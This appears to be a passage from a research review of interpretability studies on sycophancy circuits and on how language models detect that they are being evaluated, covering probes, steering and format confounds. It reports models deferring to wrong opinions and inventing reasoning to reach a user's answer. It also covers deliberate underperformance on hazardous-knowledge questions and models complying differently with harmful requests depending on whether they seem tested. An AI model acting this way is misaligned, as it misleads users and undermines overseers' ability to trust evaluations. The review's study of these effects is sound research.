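Earlier studies had found that a stated opinion begins to affect the model's predictions partway through the network. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that runs with and without an opinion diverged around layers 16 to 19. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) put the change at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, the same layers where Chen and colleagues later found that answer retrieval begins. It is reassuring that separate studies with different questions agree so closely. But the logit lens misses the opinion's arrival, so in both studies the opinion seemed to have its first effect when the model chose its answer.

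Wang and colleagues also intervened by patching Llama's last layer, which reduced sycophancy by 36%. At that depth the vector almost determines the output, so copying it mostly copies the answer and doesn't help locate where the opinion came in.

Joswin and colleagues draw a more dramatic conclusion, that the opinion erases the model's knowledge of the right answer. They trained probes on runs without a hint to read the correct option from the last position, then applied them to runs with a wrong hint. On questions where Gemma followed the hint, probe accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%. Guessing would give 25%, so the probes were consistently picking the wrong option.

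This result would be expected even without any erasure if the answer-retrieval heads carry whatever the model is about to output. A probe trained at the last position learns to decode the chosen answer, which is usually the correct one in runs without a hint. When the heads retrieve a different option, the probe decodes that option instead. The correct answer may still be available elsewhere in the model and never have reached the last position.

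One of Joswin and colleagues' own examples suggests the same thing. They asked Gemma to reason aloud about a patient with untreated diabetes, after a hint from a physician. The model worked out the right urine values, then chose an option that contradicted them. It evidently still had the knowledge, at least while reasoning in writing, so "redirected" seems a better word than "erased".

They also computed a hint vector for each question by subtracting the activations without a hint from those with one. Adding a question's own vector to the run without a hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the switches. Adding the average vector over all questions reproduced 7% or less, no better than a random vector. This fits the idea that the model passes the opinion along as a reference to part of a particular prompt, since averaging over hints that point to A, B, C and D would cancel most of the information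 in each one. It also suggests a limit on steering, because there may be no single "follow the hint" vector at that position.

### Whether expertise matters

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether models give more weight to experts. Wang and colleagues tested seven models, which agreed with a wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Some of this agreement may be due to ignorance, because the seven include older models such as OPT and Pythia, which probably could answer few of the questions correctly. When users described themselves as beginners or experts, the rate changed by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

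Joswin and colleagues attributed the same wrong hint to people at four stages of medical training. Attributing it to a board-certified physician reduced Llama's accuracy to 15%, from roughly 60% without a hint. Attributing it to a first-year student had almost no effect.

The position of the opinion in the prompt may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues put it before the question, and Joswin and colleagues put it after the options. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from the start to the end raised deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. This effect explains a difference in overall deference better than it explains why rank matters in only one of the two studies.

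The prompts also differ in who holds the opinion. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, users describe their own expertise, sometimes in vague terms such as "practitioner", while the physician is a third party whose rank bears directly on a medical question. An experiment would need to vary these factors one at a time to separate their effects. Grammatical person alone makes a difference, since Wang and colleagues found that sycophancy was 13.6 points higher on average for "I believe" than for "they believe".

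### Persuasion through the options

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also traced a circuit down to individual attention heads, using passages that argue for a wrong answer. In Llama-3, head 24 in layer 17, which copies whichever option it attends to, had by far the largest effect. When the researchers restored only this head's attention weights from a run without persuasion, the probability of the correct answer rose by 42.1 percentage points on average. Restoring the head's whole output raised the probability by 47.3 points, so persuasion works mainly by changing what the head attends to.

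The head's attention depends largely on one direction in the vectors at the options. The option with the highest value along this direction gets the most attention. Earlier heads attend to keywords in the persuasive passage and change these values. When the persuasion succeeds, the head's output jumps from the cluster for one option to the cluster for another, without a gradual loss of confidence.

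This looks much like the answer retrieval that Chen and colleagues describe, but they find the misleading information at the last token, while Sun and colleagues find it at the options. Both can be right, because changing either the query from the last position or the key from the option can change where the head attends.

Which route a model uses may depend on the order of the prompt. In a transformer of this kind, each position only receives information from earlier ones. Sun and colleagues placed the passage before the options, where it could affect them. If a user objects in a second turn, the opinion comes after the options and can only affect later positions.

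### Working backwards from a hint

An attention head may do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of heads can be hard to interpret in detail. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits made of learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model has to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate this cosine directly. The user says they worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model writes out some working, gives the cosine as 0.8, and arrives at 4. (The cosine is really about 0.755.)

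The written working doesn't reveal whether the model calculated badly or started from the user's answer. To find out, the researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the model's blocks of neurons output, and a feature at one layer can contribute to the output of later layers too. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
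2. Run the prompt with these features in place of the neurons. Add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and fix the attention weights at their original values. The output now matches the real model exactly on this prompt.
3. Calculate the direct influence of each feature on later ones. The strength of an arrow is the activation of the source feature times the weight that connects it to the target. For example, an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give 1.5. Because the attention weights are fixed, a feature's total input is simply the sum of the arrows that lead to it.
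4. Remove the features and arrows that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.
5. Suppress groups of features in the original model, to check that it behaves as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the substitute can match the model's output while using a different mechanism.

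In the cosine example, the graph led from the 4 in the hint and the 5 in the upcoming multiplication to features for dividing 4 by 5, and from there to 0.8. Suppressing these features moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the hinted answer, the model's working consistently ended at the new number. In the same test on the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

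In this case, the model agrees by inventing a step that leads to the user's answer, whereas Chen and colleagues' models only had to select an option. The example is a single prompt, which the researchers chose with a clear guess about what they would find. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

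The graph also doesn't show why the model attends to the hint at all, which is what matters most for sycophancy. Fixing the attention weights simplifies the arithmetic but hides how the model computed them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by breaking down attention scores, a method the study of harm pressure later used. The same method could show whether a feature related to sycophancy draws the model's attention to the hint in the cosine problem. Outsiders can try something similar on a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, using the graphs that include attention in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

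### Repairs and their side effects

Because the model registers the opinion before it retrieves an answer, developers can try a more targeted repair that removes the opinion and leaves retrieval alone. A flip rate or a sycophancy vector does not show where to intervene.

Sun and colleagues tried a different repair, a small learned correction to how their answer-copying heads read the options. Across four models, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points and preserved 95% to 96% of the correct answers the models gave without persuasion. The side effects were larger on a second task, in which the model chose the best of four web documents and one contained a planted instruction to prefer it. The models chose the planted document less often, by 29 to 47 points, but kept only 68% to 82% of their original choices when nothing had been planted.

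*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes removing a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models. Sycophancy fell sharply and the models kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Measuring accuracy on plain prompts can't show whether a model edited in this way still learns from its user.

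Ablating the opinion heads could well have the same drawback. Chen and colleagues studied only wrong opinions, but referring to the user's answer is useful when the user is right. A fairer test would include questions that the model gets wrong on its own but the user answers correctly.

### Beyond a single answer

The circuit explains how a model picks one token after one stated opinion. Flattery needs a different explanation, since a model that overpraises a poem has no correct answer to abandon. The circuit is also untested in long conversations, where a user may hint at a view over many turns without stating it, and the model's own earlier concessions become part of the prompt.

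When a model reasons at length before answering, the user's opinion can influence the answer through the reasoning text, so a circuit for the final letter would cover only the end of the process. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) locates sycophancy in individual sentences of the reasoning written by R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In 101 sycophantic responses, it identified 1,462 sentences that committed the model to the user's wrong answer. About 41% of these sentences contained plausible but false reasoning, and 22% treated the user's suggestion as something the answer had to satisfy.

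All three of Chen and colleagues' models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Nobody should assume that much larger models use the same heads-and-reference arrangement, especially as the number of heads involved already varies among these three. (Whether circuits found this way are stable and specific is a wider question.)

### Where the mechanism comes from

Chen and colleagues also looked for the circuit in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. A base model has no fixed notion of a user, so they inserted the wrong answer as a plain statement. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in the base and chat models. The late heads were equally strong in both, but the chat model's top early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, with an average normalised logit difference of 0.116 against 0.051.

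Assistant training therefore seems to strengthen an existing mechanism. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) makes a similar argument about how models follow cues. It isn't clear that the mechanism should be called sycophantic in the base model. If a text says that the answer is B and then begins to state the answer again, B is a sensible prediction. The same heads may become a problem only when the statement comes from a user who wants the model's own judgement.

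Behavioural evidence about base models is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that early work found sycophancy in pretrained models, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

The circuit also doesn't explain why training strengthened the early heads. Sharma and colleagues measured people's preference for agreeable answers, which is a plausible cause, but a correlation in preference data doesn't show what changed a particular head. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes the link between sycophancy and the internal changes from post-training as not well enough understood. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) studies this link by extracting a sycophancy direction from successive checkpoints, to find out when the behaviour emerges and what the training data contributes. Tracking the opinion heads through the same checkpoints,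 with different parts of the data left out, would connect the circuit to its cause more directly.

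## Evaluation awareness measured at three levels

Evaluation awareness is harder to observe from a model's outputs than sycophantic agreement, so researchers have tried measuring it in several ways, often on the same models. It is therefore a good trait for checking whether results from behaviour, activations and interventions are consistent.

### Asking the model

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real-world deployment. The best models had an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people. Typical signs of an evaluation were terms specific to evaluations, tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal exchanges.

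The result may depend on how the researcher words the question, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026) draws on a pool of 20 questions. An answer v counts as 1 for "evaluation" and 0 for "deployment", and a transcript's score is the average over the K questions asked:

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

If 15 of 20 answers are "evaluation", the score is 0.75. Seventeen of the questions mention evaluation openly, which may lead a model to search the transcript for keywords. The other three are indirect, such as whether the interaction seems to have emerged naturally.

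Averaging doesn't solve the more basic problem that asking a model about tests makes it consider them. A model that classifies transcripts well when asked might never bring up testing on its own. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked at activations for this reason.

### The first probes

Nguyen and colleagues studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their most useful probe from questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each followed once by the letter for "yes" and once by the letter for "no". They computed one difference-in-means direction per layer and scored each new prompt by its average projection over all tokens.

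They tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from real use. At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. They chose that layer by its score on these same prompts, so 0.816 is somewhat too high, but it is still well above the simple baselines.

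The probe also classified most prompts from existing deception tests as test-like, including all those from an insider-trading scenario and 94% from a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The exception was a set of short, realistic scenarios, of which it flagged 37%. If the probe does measure evaluation awareness, the model represents many safety tests as artificial.

Steering gave weaker results. The researchers told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to restore the lost 43 points. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the loss. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, which would bring accuracy to about 26%. They recovered 83% by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was deployed.

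Even the 25% is doubtful as evidence about evaluation awareness, because a feature for Japanese emoticons, which has no obvious connection to tests, recovered almost 22%. Changing the activations may have just made the model worse at following the instruction to fail.

### Separating format from context

Benchmark questions often have lettered options and rigid layouts, while real users mostly write casually. A probe that separates the two may detect only test formatting, not the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) checked this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying format and context independently. The table gives the share of prompts that each of two probes classified as evaluation.

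| Prompts | Format | Context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines from a dialogue benchmark | Casual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user requests | Casual | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Benchmark | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Devbunova trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, as most earlier work had done. In that data, format and context always go together, and the probe learned format. It classified nearly every user request rewritten in benchmark format as a test, and it missed every casually worded test prompt. Layout mattered more than style. When user requests were rewritten in formal academic prose, the share classified as tests stayed near zero.

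The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. Each format appears with both labels, so format alone can't separate the labels.

Devbunova takes this other factor to be context, but it could also be the source of the text. The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, and both deployment sets began as requests from a single collection of chats. The perfect score on dialogue openings is a warning sign, because one casual line gives a reader little reason to think it comes from a benchmark. A stronger check would use tests and user requests from collections not used to train the probe.

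Format is still legitimate evidence for a model to use, since a four-option exam question probably is part of a test. But reliance on format makes it hard for researchers to tell whether a model would recognise a test that didn't look like one. It also complicates attempts to make tests more realistic. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* uses a probe to score how realistic test prompts look, then rewrites them to resemble real use and compares the model's behaviour. Across 371 role-playing items, rewriting raised the average probe score by 30%, but if the probe mainly tracks format, the prompts may have become more casual without becoming more convincing.

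### Three definitions and 37 models

The broadest comparison so far is by Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They define evaluation awareness separately at each level:

- **Behavioural:** framing a prompt as a test or as real use changes what the model outputs.
- **Representational:** the model's activations distinguish tests from real use, whatever it outputs.
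- **Mechanistic:** particular features or directions cause the effect, so intervening on them changes it.

They first tested detection by giving 37 open models from seven families 500 of the chat transcripts that Needham and colleagues had assembled. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people and 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older commercial model. Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. Letting a model reason before it answered made no reliable difference.

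To measure effects on safety, they compared the same metric S in two contexts:

gap = |S₁ − S₂|

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, firmly refused 16.5% of harmful tasks when the prompt made them look real and 10.7% when it made them look hypothetical. It still complied with about 11%, and most of the change was a rise in ambiguous answers, which already made up 72% of the total.

They then tried four framings on 35 models with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With a language model as judge, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing had a significant effect. With a keyword-based score, only one did. Telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. So a change in behaviour after a mention of grading is poor evidence by itself that the model behaves better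 when tested. Perhaps both statements lower compliance just by suggesting that the answer matters.

Detection got much worse on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. The highest AUROC among 32 runs was 0.622, from the small Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.676 on the chat transcripts to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models scored near zero on user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, because they labelled these as tests.

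Nayan and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent awareness was sensitivity to format. That seems right, although the new test is harsh. A model loses marks for calling an exam question a test if the question began as a user's request, and for failing to recognise a single line of dialogue as part of a benchmark. Even a perfectly informed reader couldn't score highly from the text alone.

### Broken answers and intact probes

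In the study, researchers added text to prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether each prompt came from a test, and compared its answers with the output of a probe trained on the original prompts.

| Added text | Accuracy of answers | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| Request for reasoning in a fixed output format | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| Statement that the assistant is undergoing testing | 42.7% | 0.991 |
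| The same statement and a warning that training could change its values | 33.8% | 0.991 |

Nayan and colleagues infer that the additions destroy the model's answer but leave its internal representation intact. A less interesting explanation could also explain the results in both columns.

The answers got worse partly because they followed the added statement that the prompt was a test. That statement made "evaluation" a reasonable answer for every item, including the half that came from real users. The share of prompts that the model called tests rose by 42 percentage points when the statement was added.

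The probe, meanwhile, may have needed only the original wording, which was still there. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on nothing but word counts from the same 400 items, and it separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" pointed to a test and words such as "write" to real use. A probe at 0.99 therefore shows that the activations preserve differences in wording, which nobody doubted. (Nayan and colleagues also report that a difference-in-means probe stayed near chance in this comparison, so the result depends on the type of probe.)

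Their other probes are more informative, though the results are less impressive. Like those of Nguyen and colleagues, these probes used a difference in means from separate prompts about evaluation. The best layer's AUROC on the Situational Awareness Dataset ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 across the models. On the prompts that separate format from context, the probes scored from 0.63 to 0.75 across ten Gemma models. The probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.718, although the model's own answers were near chance on the same prompts.

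Some of this comes from choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores. Noël measured how much by scrambling the labels that define a direction while keeping everything else the same. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the scrambled directions' scores were 70% to 116% as far from chance as those of the published directions. A model whose best layer scores 0.72 may have some internal signal, but comparing that score with chance (0.5) exaggerates the signal.

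### Steering at three layers

Nayan and colleagues also used steering to test for a causal role. Adding a direction at a single layer barely changed detection, by at most 0.017 in three models. They then added directions at layers 4, 9 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the same time.

| Task | Unsteered | Learned directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for detecting tests in chat transcripts | 0.676 | 0.552 | 0.685 |
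| Change in success of harmful requests | – | +7.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Discrimination score on the Situational Awareness Dataset | −0.05 | 0.945 | −0.235 |

The learned directions changed results on all three tasks far more than random ones did, and reduced general ability only slightly (accuracy on maths problems fell from 84.8% to 81.8%). This is the best evidence in the study that the directions have some causal role.

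It is less clear what they changed. In the chat task, steering made the model answer "evaluation" more often for both kinds of transcript, from 79% to 85% for real tests and from 67% to 83% for deployment, so its answers distinguished the two less well. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, it labelled every deployment prompt a test, so the 0.945 can't mean that it had become good at telling tests from deployment.

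The random control also failed in the subtraction condition, where random directions lowered AUROC to 0.608, almost as far as the learned directions did (0.601). However, subtracting the learned directions made the model output "evaluation" less often, while subtracting the random ones made it do so more often.

Another odd result is that steering towards evaluation made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, whereas telling models about a grader had made them less willing on average. The direction may encode something closer to "this is only an exercise" than "someone is marking this". Both involve recognising a test, but the first gives a model a reason to answer and the second a reason to refuse.

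To look for a more specific cause, the researchers compared a probe direction in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct with the units of a sparse autoencoder, but no unit had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with it. Most of the closest units seemed to concern digits, capital letters or fragments of text in other scripts. One unit had a readable meaning, related to the word "statement" in several languages. Its average activation was 12.3 on benchmark questions and 0.04 on the casual test prompts, so it probably responds to the phrasing of benchmarks. This was a small pilot on a tiny model, and a mixture of many units could still represent the distinction between benchmark questions and casual prompts.

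### One correlation out of fifteen

Nayan and colleagues asked whether the models that scored high on one measure also scored high on the others. Only one of the 15 pairs among their six measures had a significant correlation. Models that were better at detecting tests in chat transcripts were less affected by how a harmful request was framed (ρ = −0.79). This held after they adjusted for model size. Detection in chat transcripts didn't correlate significantly with detection when format and context were separated (−0.18), or with the strength of the probe signal (−0.11).

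This is good evidence against substituting one score for another. If a developer reports that a model's transcripts rarely show it recognising tests, readers learn almost nothing about what a probe would detect.

The low correlations between measures are weaker evidence that evaluation awareness consists of several separate traits. They compare models with one another, and measures of a single trait will barely correlate if the models hardly differ in it. Similarly, arm span is a poor guide to height among people who are all about 175 cm tall.

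Unreliable measures also produce weak correlations. In the standard formula,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 to 1. Noël estimated how reliably a probe score from one choice of prompt wording ranks models, and found values between 0.012 and 0.263 in three model families. Suppose that the other measure has a reliability of 0.9. Even if the two measured exactly the same trait, the observed correlation would be about 0.49 at the upper value and 0.10 at the lower one. With around 35 models, a correlation must reach roughly 0.33 to count as significant, so a study of this size could easily miss a perfect relationship. Noël used other models, so these figures are only a guide.

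Within Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the same directions changed results on three different tasks, which suggests that the tasks share some internal cause in that model. Two tasks can share a cause in every model and still have scores that don't correlate across models, if other influences on the scores vary more than the shared cause does.

### What models write about tests

Reasoning models sometimes write that they may be being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, used such remarks to build a probe. They gave three 32B models pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether details such as web addresses looked real. A judge model marked passages of reasoning that mentioned a possible test, and the probe distinguished these from other passages with 93% to 95% accuracy.

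They then edited the weights of neurons that aligned with the probe. In QwQ-32B, editing in one direction raised the share of responses that mentioned a possible test from 17.7% to 57.9%, and editing in the other lowered it to 0.8%. Strengthening awareness made the models carry out more harmful tasks that looked hypothetical. On harmful tasks that looked real, the effect depended on the model, and suppressing awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3-32B carried them out. The edit therefore cannot serve as a general safety measure, and a model unaware of a test will not necessarily behave worse.

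That probe was built from the model's own remarks, so it isn't surprising that it controls them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used no remarks and built directions from 16 pairs of prompts, with openings such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six open models they tested, the direction at the best layer separated benchmark prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7.

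They took 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, generated three replies to each, and had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each reply showed awareness of being tested, from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and the rating of the reply was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted the ratings better than the probe did.

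So the prompts that looked most test-like internally were not the ones on which models mentioned a test. But the comparison had little chance of finding a strong link. All 1,000 prompts came from a test, so the probe could only rank tests against other tests. The rarity of remarks also limits the correlation. If a share p of replies score above zero, and they are exactly the replies to the prompts that the probe ranks highest, the rank correlation is only about

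√(3p(1 − p))

For Qwen3-32B, where p was about 5.3%, perfect agreement would give 0.39. The observed peak of 0.188 is almost half of that, though a random direction reached 0.134. For the Nemotron model, where p was 0.17%, perfect agreement would give 0.07. The practical warning still holds, because someone who read only the replies would see almost no sign of a distinction that the probes detected in every model.

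The internal signal didn't predict the remarks, but steering along it increased them. The average rating rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, about 0.7 in Olmo-3-7B, and only 0.2 in Olmo-3-32B. Qwen3-32B often produced empty replies. One possible reason for the difference is that steering pushes activations much further than ordinary prompts do. Another is that steering along a direction built from the words "AI evaluator" makes a model more likely to mention evaluators, so it could write about tests more often without having drawn any conclusion about its situation.

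Heidari and colleagues also followed both measures through the published training stages of the Olmo-3 models. The base models already separated tests from real use. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of assistant training, strengthened the separation and rotated the direction, to a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the original in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. Later stages hardly moved it (0.998 or higher). Remarks about tests also became more common during supervised fine-tuning, and the share of replies scoring above zero rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in the 7B model.

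A base model is trained on many benchmarks and conversations, so we would expect it to distinguish them. Researchers found something similar for sycophancy, where a usable direction and most of the opinion heads also existed before assistant training.

### Whether larger models are more aware

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that probe scores rise with model size along a power law. It covered 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but most model families had only a few sizes, and it left out the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous. If the law held, developers could forecast how evaluation-aware a future model would be.

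*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* tested more sizes within each family and found no such law. The best AUROC in the Qwen 2.5 family rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest. The layer with the strongest signal also tended to be late in small models and early in large ones.

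Noël's experiment suggests why the two studies disagree. Noël paired each of six wordings that present a prompt as an evaluation with each of six that present it as ordinary use, kept the tasks identical, and built a probe direction from each of the 36 pairs. In four Qwen 2.5 models, one evaluation wording gave a correlation between probe score and model size of +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending on the ordinary-use wording it was paired with. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

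Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between models. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), while directions built from different wordings had an average similarity of 0.37. Adding test items therefore won't fix the problem. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine combinations of wording, even if models differ as much as earlier studies implied.

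The power law held after the one correction that Noël could apply to the published data, which lowered its correlation from 0.600 to 0.561. The evidence for the shift between layers is weaker, because the best layer typically moved across about a quarter of the network when Noël resampled the test items. The published positions are therefore too imprecise to establish a trend.

Behavioural evidence suggests that evaluation awareness grows modestly with model size. Nayan and colleagues found that detection of evaluations in chat transcripts rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters, less than some models gained from instruction tuning.

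Larger models may also rely on different cues. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the stated reasons. In models with close to 12 billion, they made up about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or inferring what the user wanted to find out.

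A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers also estimated how much each token contributed to the classification in two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one, which is consistent with larger models relying less on a few telltale markers. Interventions showed a similar pattern. Steering alone reversed 15.5% to 23.5% of "evaluation" judgements in the three smallest models, but about 40% in Gemma-3-12B and Phi-3 Medium. Steering combined with edits to the prompt reversed about 70% on average. The evidence for this trend comes from only a handful of models, all much smaller than today's leading ones.

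### Other kinds of self-knowledge

Situational awareness also includes self-knowledge. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for six states, including evaluation awareness, perceived risk and the model's estimate of its own ability. The directions were nearly perpendicular in all five models, with no cosine similarity above 0.25, so evaluation awareness was more than a general sense that something is at stake.

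Steering changed the model's behaviour for some states but not others. In Qwen3-14B, strengthening the direction for ability raised accuracy on maths problems from 25% to 44%. The probes could detect whether the prompt described the audience as an expert or a beginner, but steering along the audience direction barely changed the replies. Li and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the audience without using it, although they may have steered along the wrong direction.

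The names of these states may overstate what the probes detect. The prompts for "ability" described the model as either a mathematical expert or a small model that often makes mistakes. The probe therefore detects how the prompt describes the model, which may differ from any estimate of its ability the model would reach by itself.

Models can also learn about themselves from training, without any description in the prompt. In a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, a model read documents saying that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin replies in German. When prompted as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though no example had shown it doing so. This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model applies information from its training data to a prompt that doesn't contain it. It matters for evaluation awareness because a model could combine scattered facts about how developers run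 tests and later use them to recognise a test.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple mechanism in some cases. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option in many invented scenarios, without labelling it as risky. Models trained this way can describe themselves as risk-seeking, which looks like self-examination.

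The researchers restricted the training to a small add-on at one layer, so that they could see exactly what it contributed:

h′ = h + u(x)

Here h is the original output at that layer and u(x) is what the add-on contributes for input x. The contributions were almost parallel, even between a training example and an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, although u(x) could have pointed in a different direction for every input. Fine-tuning had in effect produced a steering vector. A single constant vector, trained in place of the add-on, produced the same self-descriptions at least as well.

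They suggest that the model already represents risk, and that some parts of it use this representation to choose an option while others use it to describe a character. Moving the activations towards risk changes both the choices and the descriptions. The model can then describe its new tendency correctly without observing its own choices. For a model trained to be safe, the tokens closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

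The same explanation worked for models that learned which city a code name stood for from its distances to other cities, or which function a code name stood for from its inputs and outputs. In these cases, the researchers added the vector only at the code name. Repeated training runs gave quite different vectors with similar effects, so here too no single vector should be treated as *the* representation.

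The account doesn't cover conditional self-knowledge. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A constant vector was enough to produce this behaviour, apparently because it changed what the last position attended to, which made the model sensitive to the trigger. But neither the vector nor ordinary fine-tuning enabled the model to report that it had a trigger. "I take risks when I see this phrase" has the same form as "I behave differently when I am being tested", which is the kind of self-knowledge that matters most for evaluations. They also didn't test facts learned from documents, like those in the Pangolin experiment, and a single vector may be too simple to store many such facts.

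## Traits that split inside the model and traits that share a cause

Measures of evaluation awareness barely correlate across models, which could mean that the term covers several traits or only that the measures are unreliable. Researchers can also look inside a single model to test whether a term covers several traits. If "sycophancy" is one trait in that model, an intervention on its internal cause should change all its forms together. Conversely, traits with different names can turn out to share a cause.

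### Agreement, genuine agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise with genuine agreement, in which the model repeats a user's true claim. The two kinds of agreement can look alike in the model's output, because the model repeats the user's number whether the user wrongly says that 18 − 12 is 5 or correctly says that it is 6.

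The researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual questions. They varied independently whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise, then built a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the vectors for agreeing with a user who was right and agreeing with a user who was wrong were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but this fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise vector's cosine similarity with each agreement vector stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

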